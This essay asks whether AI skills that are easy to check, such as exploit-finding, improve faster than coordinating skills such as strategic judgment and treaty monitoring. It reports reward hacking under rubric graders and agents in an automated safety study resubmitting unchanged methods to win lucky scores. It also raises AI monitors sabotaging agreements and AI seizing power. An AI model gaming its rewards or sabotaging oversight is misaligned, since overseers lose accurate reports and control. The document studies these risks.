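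Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were poorly balanced. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% to being correct or leaving something out. This is understandable, because rubric writers can list what a good answer should mention but not every way it might mislead. However, the evidence for this explanation is only correlational. The judges without rubrics were also models, so some of the gap may come from their own bias against long answers.

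*MetaRubric* (2026) shows how one grading mistake can make training reinforce an answer it should discourage. It found that a judge may still award credit for part of an answer after that part has been deleted. Suppose four attempts score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, but 0.2 of the first attempt's score is for something it doesn't contain. GRPO reinforces that attempt because it beats the average of 0.5. Without the mistake, it would score 0.4 against an average of 0.45, and GRPO would make it less likely.

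Other researchers are trying to catch or prevent this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, so that a model can rely less on any one loophole. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for faults before training begins.

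### Is checking really easier than producing?

These results bear on an old argument in AI safety about whether people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Optimists say that checking work is generally easier than doing it, as with the sudoku. Sceptics answer that puzzles are a biased sample, since people enjoy them partly because they can tell when they have solved one.

The sceptics' favourite example is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial to do, but Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Optimists reply that a checker doesn't need to handle every program, because it can reject confusing ones and require one that obviously stops. Similarly, a customer who orders a pile of sand over six inches tall can send back one whose height is too close to six inches to measure.

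That works well until someone tries to fool the checker. A program can seem certain to stop but hide a flaw that keeps it running. Its writer needs only one flaw that the checker will miss, so the checker has to withstand every program the writer could find. Training puts similar pressure on a checker, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If a checker wrongly passed one attempt in a million, most users would never notice. But a run with R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would produce about five such passes, and training would reinforce whatever caused them.

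Another model can help by looking for flaws. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* argues that a person who would struggle to find a bug in a large program can much more easily confirm one that a model has pointed out. This is probably the optimists' best answer. But confirming one bug doesn't show that there are no others, and people can't easily count the flaws that both they and the model missed. Outside software, even a flaw that someone points out can be hard to confirm. For example, a critic might say that a treaty will collapse when a new government takes office, but the negotiators couldn't test that claim.

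### Advisers, agreements and mediators

None of these experiments trained a coordination tool, so what follows is inference from failures that researchers have observed elsewhere.

If experts reward plans that look thorough, a model that gives advice might learn to sound wise by discussing every option and attaching a caution to each, while getting more of the facts wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues observed this combination in medical answers. It would probably appear in strategic advice too, though this is an inference.

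A model could earn a high score for drafting an agreement that leaves out enforcement. Suppose a rubric for a fishing treaty has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which asks for boat inspections and penalties for overfishing. Penalties are the part governments are least willing to accept, so a model may reach a deal more easily without them. The draft then loses at most a tenth of its reward, and loses nothing if the judge marks the criterion as met because of the inspections alone. About a third of the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues classified were judges giving credit for half-met criteria, but the treaty example is hypothetical.

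An AI mediator could learn to please whoever grades it. Suppose two neighbours arguing about a hedge both give 9 out of 10 to a promise to keep it "at a reasonable height" and 6 out of 10 to a promise to cut it to two metres every March. A mediator trained on those ratings would learn to write the vague promise, and the neighbours would probably be arguing again by summer. If only one neighbour graded it, the mediator could learn to take that neighbour's side. The closest observed cases are chatbots, such as the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Nobody has yet shown that a mediator trained on ratings writes vaguer agreements, but a fairly easy test would be to ask the parties a month later what they thought they had agreed to.

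### Useful assistants from imperfect proxies

Weak proxies have nevertheless produced useful assistants. Developers have used learned models of human preferences to train systems that summarise, answer questions and follow instructions, so an imperfect reward does not always ruin a model.

The over-optimization curves help explain why it did. True quality rises before it falls, so a developer who stops early keeps most of the gain. DeepSeek tried to do this by using its preference model for only 400 steps. Fresh feedback also helps, because people can mark down a new trick once they notice it. In the repaired version of the reading experiment, a model of general chatbot preferences raised accuracy by 23 points, though nobody had designed it for that task.

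Stopping early requires knowing when quality has peaked, which the training reward doesn't show. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off or begun to fall. They found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. It measures how likely the model is, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it gives when it can see the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score.

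That could be valuable for strategic advice, where a better judge may not exist. But the researchers had to compare the warning sign with a panel to know that it worked. It also measures how well a model has learned its rubric, so it probably wouldn't reveal that the rubric omitted enforcement.

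## Can skills that are hard to check catch up?

Strategic judgment is hard to reward well, but it could still improve. A model might pick it up while training on mathematics and code, better graders might replace the weak ones, or the skill might become easier to check once models get better at it. Each possibility has some evidence behind it, but most of that evidence comes from skills that are already fairly easy to check.

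### Transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Most that did well in mathematics hadn't carried the gains over to other tasks. The training method seemed to matter most, so the researchers trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, while another learned to imitate a stronger model's written solutions.

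| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and accuracy | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% rather than 51.0%, but 60.0% doesn't match its own four scores.) Imitation greatly hurt performance outside reasoning, while reinforcement learning didn't hurt it on average. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning builds on the model's own attempts, so it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues did find smaller changes in the output and internal representations of the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

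They summarise transfer with an index:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

On the tests in the table's last row, the reinforcement learning copy scored 29.3. Nearly all of this came from one test of answering questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The other three tests improved by only about 8% on average, and without the first test the index would be about 5. The low starting score on that test may also mean that the model was giving its answers in the wrong format, in which case training mostly taught it to use the right one.

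All of these tests have answer keys, so the study is evidence that skill spreads from one checkable task to another. It doesn't show whether training on mathematics makes a model better at tasks that are hard to check, such as judging treaties.

Training on more varied tasks may transfer better. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 small training environments for tasks such as sorting lists, solving sudokus and finding integrals. Each one generates endless problems, checks the answers with a program and moves to harder problems once the model gets 90% right at the current top level. On 50 environments held back for testing, models trained on 256 environments did better than those trained on 16, 4 or 1.

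The researchers then took a 1.5-billion-parameter version of ProRL that had stopped improving on its original training data. Training it in all 400 environments for about 1,100 hours of chip time raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training for another 3,600 hours had added only 0.49 points. So more varied training can help a model that has stopped improving on its original data, though all six benchmarks cover mathematics, code or logic. Zeng and colleagues leave creative writing and research reports to future work, partly because the difficulty of tasks without a clear structure is hard to control.

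### Amodei's doubt and Greenblatt's impression

Dario Amodei expects more varied training to help reinforcement learning generalise, as it did for pretraining. In a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, and that generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web.

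Amodei put the chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Part of his remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR (the gene-editing method) or writing a novel. He was "almost certain" of a reliable path to these too. When Patel objected that stressing verification suggested a lack of faith in generalisation, Amodei answered that models already generalise substantially from verifiable tasks to others. He gave no measurements, and his company benefits if people believe him, so his doubt is probably more informative than his confidence.

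Greenblatt is less optimistic about judgment, or "taste", which he describes in his March post for Redwood Research as making good calls when the right choice isn't obvious. He says models have quite bad taste in many fields, especially those where reinforcement learning is harder, and he thinks their taste is improving substantially more slowly than their general skill as agents.

His tentative explanation is that taste comes from either pretraining or reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't currently transfer well between fields. In fields where developers can't do much reinforcement learning, taste would then improve only as fast as pretraining does, which he estimates is two to three times slower than AI overall. If checkable skills took one year to go from useful to expert, taste in those fields would take two or three.

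This is one researcher's impression, and taste has no standard measure, but the impression comes from long practical use. When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety research projects, the AI's poor judgment was his biggest obstacle. He often compensated by making the AI do the project far more thoroughly than a person with good judgment would need to. That works when extra work is easy to add, as it is in most software. It doesn't work for a government choosing a treaty, because signing more treaties can't make up for a poor choice.

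The two views are compatible if training on checkable tasks does improve other skills, but only weakly. Amodei himself described a possible future in which many skills generalise from checkable tasks but some never fully do.

### Better graders

Rubrics have produced the clearest gains on open-ended tasks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a stronger model turned a reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and a judge model used the rubric to set the reward. The best version outscored models trained with a judge that gave a mark out of ten, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

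The smaller gain is more trustworthy because persuasive wording can't raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test. HealthBench, like the training, uses rubrics, and the same judge model graded both, so some of the 31% gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly.

A further experiment used 1,000 HealthBench conversations to compare what the judge had to work with during training:

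| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the model's answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The third row matters most for strategic advice, where no reference answer exists. A rubric helped a good deal even without a reference answer, but the model that wrote it had presumably been trained on plenty of medical text. It would have much less relevant training data for a kind of treaty that nobody has tried.

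Earlier experiments showed that models also learn to exploit a fixed rubric. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by changing the rubric during training. Their model writes eight stories from one prompt, and a frozen copy of the same model compares them in pairs on a single criterion. A story that beats five of the seven others scores 5/7. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion and give it half the weight, while the older ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, each of the four older ones counts for 12.5%.

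Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Gains from training on a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred steps, while this method kept improving the model past 1,000. On one fiction benchmark, the model trained with this method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, against 57.5% for the model trained on the fixed rubric. On another writing benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0 before training. The original model had only 4 billion parameters, so beating its stories is a fairly low bar.

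The method needed no human ratings and no stronger judge. It works because the model can recognise a better story than it can reliably write, which Motwani and colleagues define as a gap:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}[\text{quality of its own pick from } N \text{ stories}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{quality of one story}]$$

The gap was positive with as few as two stories, and it was wider for an 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. If this trend continues in larger models, better models will also be better at grading their own work, which is probably the best reason to expect hard-to-check skills to improve faster.

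But this only works if the model can judge answers better than it can produce them. Readers can notice within a page that a story is dull, which is easier than writing a good one. If a model can't predict which of two treaties will last, its picks will be no better than chance, and training on them will teach it nothing about treaties. If it consistently picks the treaty that sounds better, training will make it worse.

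Many tasks are partly checkable, so a program can do some of the grading. For a draft trade agreement, a program could check that the tariff tables match the text, and a judge model could grade clarity. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the grading this way for questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response and a program checks it. A judge model grades the other criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which training on a mixture of program-checked problems and rubric-graded questions beat training on either alone.

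Even under a rubric, the parts that are easiest to judge seem to improve first. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run on 402 instruction-following prompts, in which judging cost about $12 in total. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. Scores on a separate instruction-following test rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

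A judge can also reason before it grades. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the judge adapts its criteria to the answers and compares the answers in pairs, instead of giving each a single mark. This should catch more bad arguments, but reasoning can't supply a fact the judge doesn't have, such as whether a rival government is bluffing.

### Arguments that a program can check

Mathematicians can avoid judge models by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. The economist Tom Cunningham predicts in *LLM verification* (2025) that other kinds of documents will come with something similar, a checklist that several language models have marked, covering points such as whether the facts are accurate and the logic is consistent. A legal memo might come with a check of its citations, and a tax return with a check against each rule.

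No measured gains support this prediction yet, and most of his checklist relies on judge models, which are much less reliable than Lean. The checklist would still help with arguments that fail for simple reasons, such as a false citation or a contradiction between two sections.

A formal proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose an adviser argues that an arms agreement will hold because inspectors can visit every missile site and a government that expects to be caught won't cheat. Once someone has written the argument out precisely, a program could confirm that it is valid, but not that there are no hidden sites, and the negotiators mostly disagree about premises like that one. Cunningham makes a related distinction between properties that people can judge from the document and properties that depend on the outside world, which remain hard to check.

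### Partial progress

A skill can also seem impossible to check only because models are still so bad at it. The trial that scored 12 models against 14 requirements shows how gradually that can change. The models had to reproduce an experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows. One program argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six of them.

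GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in place of the hardest code. One of o1's three attempts was the first to contain a genuine debate with a proper search for good moves. Later models wrote code that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar help its opponent. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts largely worked.

People who judge models from daily use tend to apply a pass mark, which hides this kind of progress. If a model's research ideas improve from hopeless to poor, a researcher still rejects them all and may conclude that nothing has changed. This could explain some of the apparently slow progress in taste.

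But this was a single coding task, and its author could list the requirements because a published paper had already described a correct version. Nobody could write such a list for a research idea that no one has had yet.

### Automated safety research

Anthropic has turned some protective work into tasks with a graded score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and got a score.

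Each method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that it closed. A geometric mean multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a method that closes 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This prevents an agent from scoring well while neglecting a benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

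The agents made progress on all ten problems. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the distance. For every problem, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers got only one try, while the agents tested about 150 methods and kept the best, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result mainly suggests that rapid trial and error works well when a benchmark can score each try.

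The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Results on small models may not carry over to the largest ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's guidance. Their methods recovered 97% of the performance that the strong model would otherwise lose, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent seven days adjusting known ones. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production system, the improvement was half a point, within the noise.

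Chen and colleagues had more success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, found training data that closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. But both figures come from the automated audit whose scores Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so they may overstate how well its method works.

Chen and colleagues also warn that safety could improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Five agents can finish 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours, but 150 two-day tests would take them 60 days. Rare or new failures may have no benchmark.

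*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if AIs doing hard-to-supervise safety research aren't trying to sabotage it, their work may contain systematic errors that neither they nor the people checking it notice. A developer could then be confident that its next model is safe when it isn't.

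## Do dangerous skills therefore outpace coordinating ones?

Premise 3 is that catastrophe-relevant skills are generally easier to check than coordination-relevant ones. The table rates four skills of each kind on Wei's five properties. The ratings are judgments, not measurements. They apply to the version of each skill that developers can most easily train models in, so forecasting means predicting events weeks or months ahead, and negotiation means bargaining in a simulation.

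| Skill | Kind | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-finding | Dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Weapons-relevant biology | Dangerous | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Persuasion | Dangerous | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Long autonomous action | Dangerous | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Forecasting | Coordinating | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
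| Negotiation | Coordinating | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Treaty monitoring | Coordinating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Strategic judgment | Coordinating | No | No | No | No | No |

If a "yes" counts as 2 points and a "partly" as 1, the dangerous skills average 7 out of 10 and the coordinating skills average 6. Strategic judgment accounts for the whole difference, since the other three coordinating skills average 8. These scores are crude, because they weight every property equally and depend on which skills are in the table. But they suggest that premise 3 is weak as a claim about the two groups, and much stronger as a comparison of hacking with strategic judgment.

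The ratings for coordinating skills are probably too high. A simulated company network runs much the same software as a real one, so an exploit that works in the simulation will often work on a real network. Negotiating with a simulated supplier is much less like negotiating with a foreign ministry. So even where results look equally easy to check, simulated practice may teach an AI less about diplomacy than about hacking.

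### The case for the asymmetry

Hacking and AI research engineering are the best evidence for premise 3, because programs can score much of the work in both and AI systems are already strong at them. Strategic judgment has no comparable check, and Greenblatt's impression is that it is improving more slowly.

These cases matter more than the averages because a single dangerous skill that develops early may be enough for a catastrophe. Slow AI progress in biology wouldn't help much against an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Agreements tend to need several skills together, since governments have to foresee a danger, find terms they can all accept and check that everyone keeps to them.

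Checkable skills may also benefit more from extra computing power after training. Tillman describes models that keep improving when they get far more computing power for one task than they normally used per task in training. He expects this to work best where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics and hacking. If he's right, a well-funded attacker could spend 1,000 times the usual amount on one important target and get a much better attack, while a government that spent as much on advice about one treaty might get advice that was longer but no better. Tillman expects the benefit to spread to other fields as models learn to notice subtler progress.

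Companies can also improve dangerous skills without meaning to. Allison and Herzog point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that nobody would build a model just for designing bombs, because it would have hardly any customers. But companies want general models that are good at mathematics, code and science, and a model trained for spreadsheets or drug discovery may also learn some of the geometry of explosives.

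### Treaty monitoring is often checkable

Monitoring a treaty means checking whether each side is keeping its promises, and much of this is physical measurement. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but a treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts developed equipment to distinguish them by their neutron emissions.

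AI already does some of this work. According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes, combining evidence from ground vibrations, sound waves and radioactive particles. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies machine learning to gamma rays from very small nuclear tests. A developer can train such systems on recorded events and check their answers immediately.

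Better monitoring can make a weaker treaty sufficient. Suppose sensors record 10,000 tremors in a year, one from a secret nuclear test and the rest from earthquakes. A monitoring system flags the test but also 0.5% of the earthquakes, so inspectors have about 51 alarms to consider. If they can visit seven sites, they have about a 14% chance of reaching the right one, compared with about 6% if they can visit three. A system with a tenth as many false alarms would leave only six alarms in total. Seven visits would cover them all, and three would give inspectors a 50% chance of reaching the test site.

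The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over these same numbers of inspections. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three a year and the United States was asking for seven. Other differences also remained, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

Countries can check some arms limits by satellite, without inspectors. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a way to keep the limits of New START, the last treaty on US and Russian strategic arsenals, after its expiry in February 2026. AI could help find, classify and count bombers in satellite images. Each country would also open its missile silos as satellites passed overhead, and could uncover the tips of its missiles so that the other side could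 count the warheads. Satellite images couldn't distinguish real warheads from decoys, but the count would still give an upper limit on the number of real ones.

Past cases are less reliable as training data when a government was trying to hide something. International inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991. A model trained on earlier records, with Iraq marked as compliant, would have learned to overlook signs of a secret programme. Developers could partly avoid this by staging exercises in which one team hides equipment and the model looks for it, although a real government might hide things in ways the team hadn't thought of.

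Monitoring agreements about AI is harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that nothing like the neutron test can show that an AI system will cause harm before it does. Daley therefore considers monitoring computing power, because a large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can see. But better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same computing power, so a country could obey a limit on computing power and still get the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

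Cryptography could help with confidentiality. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a country might prove that its declared chips had stayed under an agreed limit while keeping its training methods secret. A program can check the proof, much as Lean checks a mathematical one. The proof wouldn't reveal a hidden data centre. Daley adds that a government would still have to judge how much remaining risk it should accept.

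More capable AI could either strengthen or undermine such monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI systems could improve verification methods, but warns that a superintelligent system might find new ways to make advanced chips without using the supply chain that inspectors watch. An AI monitor with goals of its own might also sabotage the agreement. It is therefore much easier to check whether an AI can find violations than whether it is willing to report them.

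### Attackers need judgment too

Some catastrophes also depend on skills that are hard to check. According to Allison and Herzog, a government that wants nuclear weapons can build up civilian technology and delay the decision, work on a bomb in secret, or rush to finish one openly. The best choice depends on how well other countries can detect the work and how they would respond. A government that guesses wrong may lose its facilities to an airstrike and can't choose again, so it has as little chance to practise as a government deciding whether to sign a treaty.

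The same is true of an AI system trying to hold power against human opposition for months. Weak strategic judgment would slow both that kind of catastrophe and the agreements meant to prevent it. It offers less protection against quick attacks, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, or attacks in which people supply the strategy and AI supplies the checkable parts. Premise 3 is most worrying for these two kinds of attack.

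### Equal skill, unequal effect

An attacker can use a new tool alone, but a coordination tool often works only if several parties accept it. Suppose five governments each have a 70% chance of accepting an AI monitor. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five accept is about 17%. On the same assumption, if five criminal groups each have only a 10% chance of adopting an AI hacking tool, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. Real governments influence one another, so the chance that all five accept could be much higher or lower, but the monitor would still need more parties to agree than the hacking tool does.

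Trust is a large part of the problem. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI arbitrators that could settle disputes quickly and cheaply. But even a fair arbitrator would be of little use until both sides believed it was fair and courts enforced its decisions. Automated negotiation would also need security that isn't yet possible for high-stakes talks. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses do.

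An organisation could build trust in an AI arbitrator by running it alongside human arbitrators, who would still make the actual decisions. A developer could also train the AI by comparing its decisions with the humans' decisions. But the human decisions would be another proxy, and an AI trained to match them would also learn the humans' biases.

Monitoring tools can also sit unused. Allison and Herzog report that promising algorithms may wait for years because of concerns about sovereignty, commercial secrecy, testing requirements or bureaucracy. Detection has tended to improve in sudden steps after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. They express the balance between hiding and detecting as

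$$\text{RAI}(t) = P(t) - D(t)$$

where P is the ability to hide a nuclear programme, D is the ability to detect one, and RAI stands for relative advantage index. They start P at 20 and D at 50, in arbitrary units. Suppose P then rises by 8 points a year while D stays the same until a crisis in year five adds 20. The hiders would be ahead from a little before the end of year four until the crisis. A detection tool that was ready in year one but stayed on the shelf wouldn't shorten that period at all. Allison and Herzog offer the index as a way to think about the race, not as a prediction.

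A monitoring tool could be very valuable if both sides adopt it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each side can safely pause only if it would have time to respond to secret progress by the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a cheating follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months by month 24. As the time to respond shrinks, each side needs more monitoring to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them.

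| Change to Gan's example | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both sides do matched, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

Halving the cost of monitoring therefore extends the pause by about 13 months. That would be a large effect for a tool that mostly automates inspection, though the pause would still fall well short of the five years in the proposal Gan examines. The dates are calculated to decimal places but are much less certain than that, because they depend on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative scenario.

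Gan's model counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the risk that it will reveal secrets. Daley thinks this risk can make a better monitor harder to accept. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in electricity and chip records might also work out how a rival organises its laboratories. The rival then shares less data, which makes compliance harder to judge, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access. A more capable monitor can therefore make agreement harder unless its builders can also limit what it reveals.

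Some coordination tools avoid most of these problems. A diplomat can use a forecasting system without asking anyone's permission. A government may even want its rival to have good tools for finding deals, though never for finding exploits. So governments have a reason to share some coordination tools freely, which could offset part of the delay in adoption.

### Changing the order

Some researchers want to change which AI skills arrive first. The idea goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make the dangerous ones safer. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) calls the AI version "differential AI development".

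It isn't always clear which technologies are beneficial. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which defends a country but might also make it more willing to strike first. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. AI tools for treaty monitoring raise the same disagreement, because software that finds hidden missile sites can also find dissidents.

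Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought wrote *AI Tools for Existential Security*, the best-known proposal for speeding up helpful skills. They prefer this to slowing down dangerous ones because it makes fewer enemies and one group can start without everyone else's agreement. Their essay suggests four kinds of work:

1. Collect data and build tests for useful tasks. For example, someone could collect records of bad decisions to train an adviser that warns against similar mistakes, or build a benchmark for negotiation tools.
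2. Build scaffolding that helps existing models do particular jobs.
3. Persuade companies and governments to spend computing power on helpful uses.
4. Remove other barriers to adoption, for example with better interfaces and stronger privacy.

The tests are the most direct response to Wei's law, because they try to make a skill easier to check. They work best where a good measure is possible. Training on a negotiation benchmark that scored only the user's gains could make a model better at lying as well as bargaining, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that the ideal measure would improve the intended skill with little effect on others. The work on adoption matters because even a perfect training signal wouldn't lead two governments to trust the same mediator.

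*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a more specific proposal for treaty monitoring. A project at a US national laboratory would develop ways to verify limits on powerful AI, including monitoring mechanisms in the hardware, with the chip company NVIDIA under contract to help. This would let the government start work on the technology before deciding whether it wanted an agreement.

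The philosopher William MacAskill, also at Forethought, has applied differential development to proposals for an international AI project. He would give the project a monopoly only on very large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could keep building other advanced systems, whereas such proposals usually give the project control over all frontier development.

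Governments would meanwhile pay for helpful skills such as forecasting, policy advice and finding mutually beneficial treaties. They could offer subsidies and prizes, or promise to buy systems that reach a certain standard. MacAskill argues that outside countries would have less reason to race if they also got access to these benefits.

He acknowledges that the project might miss some dangerous abilities, and that someone could retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. Separating permitted skills from forbidden ones may be even harder, because AI research is largely programming, and programming is one of the most profitable uses of AI. A company that improved its coding assistant would probably make it better at AI research too.

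Prizes and purchase commitments also need a way to check who has earned the money. A government could promise $20 million for a system that beats professional forecasters on 1,000 questions. It couldn't write an equally clear condition for good advice about a thirty-year treaty, and would have to rely on expert ratings or another proxy. These payments would therefore help most with coordinating skills that are already fairly easy to check. Subsidies have less of this problem, because a government can pay for research before anyone knows whether it will work.

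### Would companies build these tools anyway?

One objection is that markets will provide helpful tools without special effort, because businesses want accurate forecasts and better merger negotiations. Start-ups have already built forecasting systems that compete with skilled humans, which gives this objection some support.

Forethought largely accepts that markets will take up many of the best opportunities. It also warns that later AI may make today's work trivial to repeat, or that new kinds of models may make it irrelevant. But it argues that markets may take a year or two to respond, and that even a few months could matter at a crucial time. Funders can also choose tools that markets neglect, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments involving people.

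A small speed-up matters only if the dangerous skill and the skill that protects against it would arrive at about the same time. If the dangerous skill will arrive in 20 months and the protective one in 23, bringing the protective skill forward by four months reverses the order. If the protective skill is five years away, the same four months change almost nothing. The argument for small speed-ups is therefore stronger for forecasting and monitoring, which developers can already train, than for strategic judgment.

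Commercial incentives also differ among the coordinating skills. Forethought expects companies to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration, but thinks confidential monitoring will need money from governments or charities, because it may require a large upfront investment and its benefits go to everyone. Tools that use a lot of computing power might help rich organisations bargain without helping whole societies cooperate.

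*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026) builds on the original proposal, describing tools for reasoning and coordination in much more detail. One part of the series, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), outlines two services, one that would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine and one that would explore the likely consequences of a decision. Because these are only designs, they don't yet show that the development of such tools can be sped up.

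Judging by public examples, most investment in training environments currently goes to ordinary office work. Fortune (2026) reports that the start-up Deeptune raised $43 million to build environments that imitate the work of accountants, customer support staff and engineers who keep software running. Public environments for negotiation are far smaller. *GPU Budget Negotiation Arena* (2026) lets models bargain and form coalitions over scarce computer chips, and reports 180 training episodes. *NegotiateAI* (2026), a hackathon project, teaches a model to "win" at buying supplies for a company.

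AI companies may have much larger negotiation environments that they don't publish. But a commercial environment would probably reward a better deal for one side, as NegotiateAI does. An environment for treaty negotiators would also need to reward terms that both sides could monitor and would still accept a year later, and it's hard to see who would pay for one.
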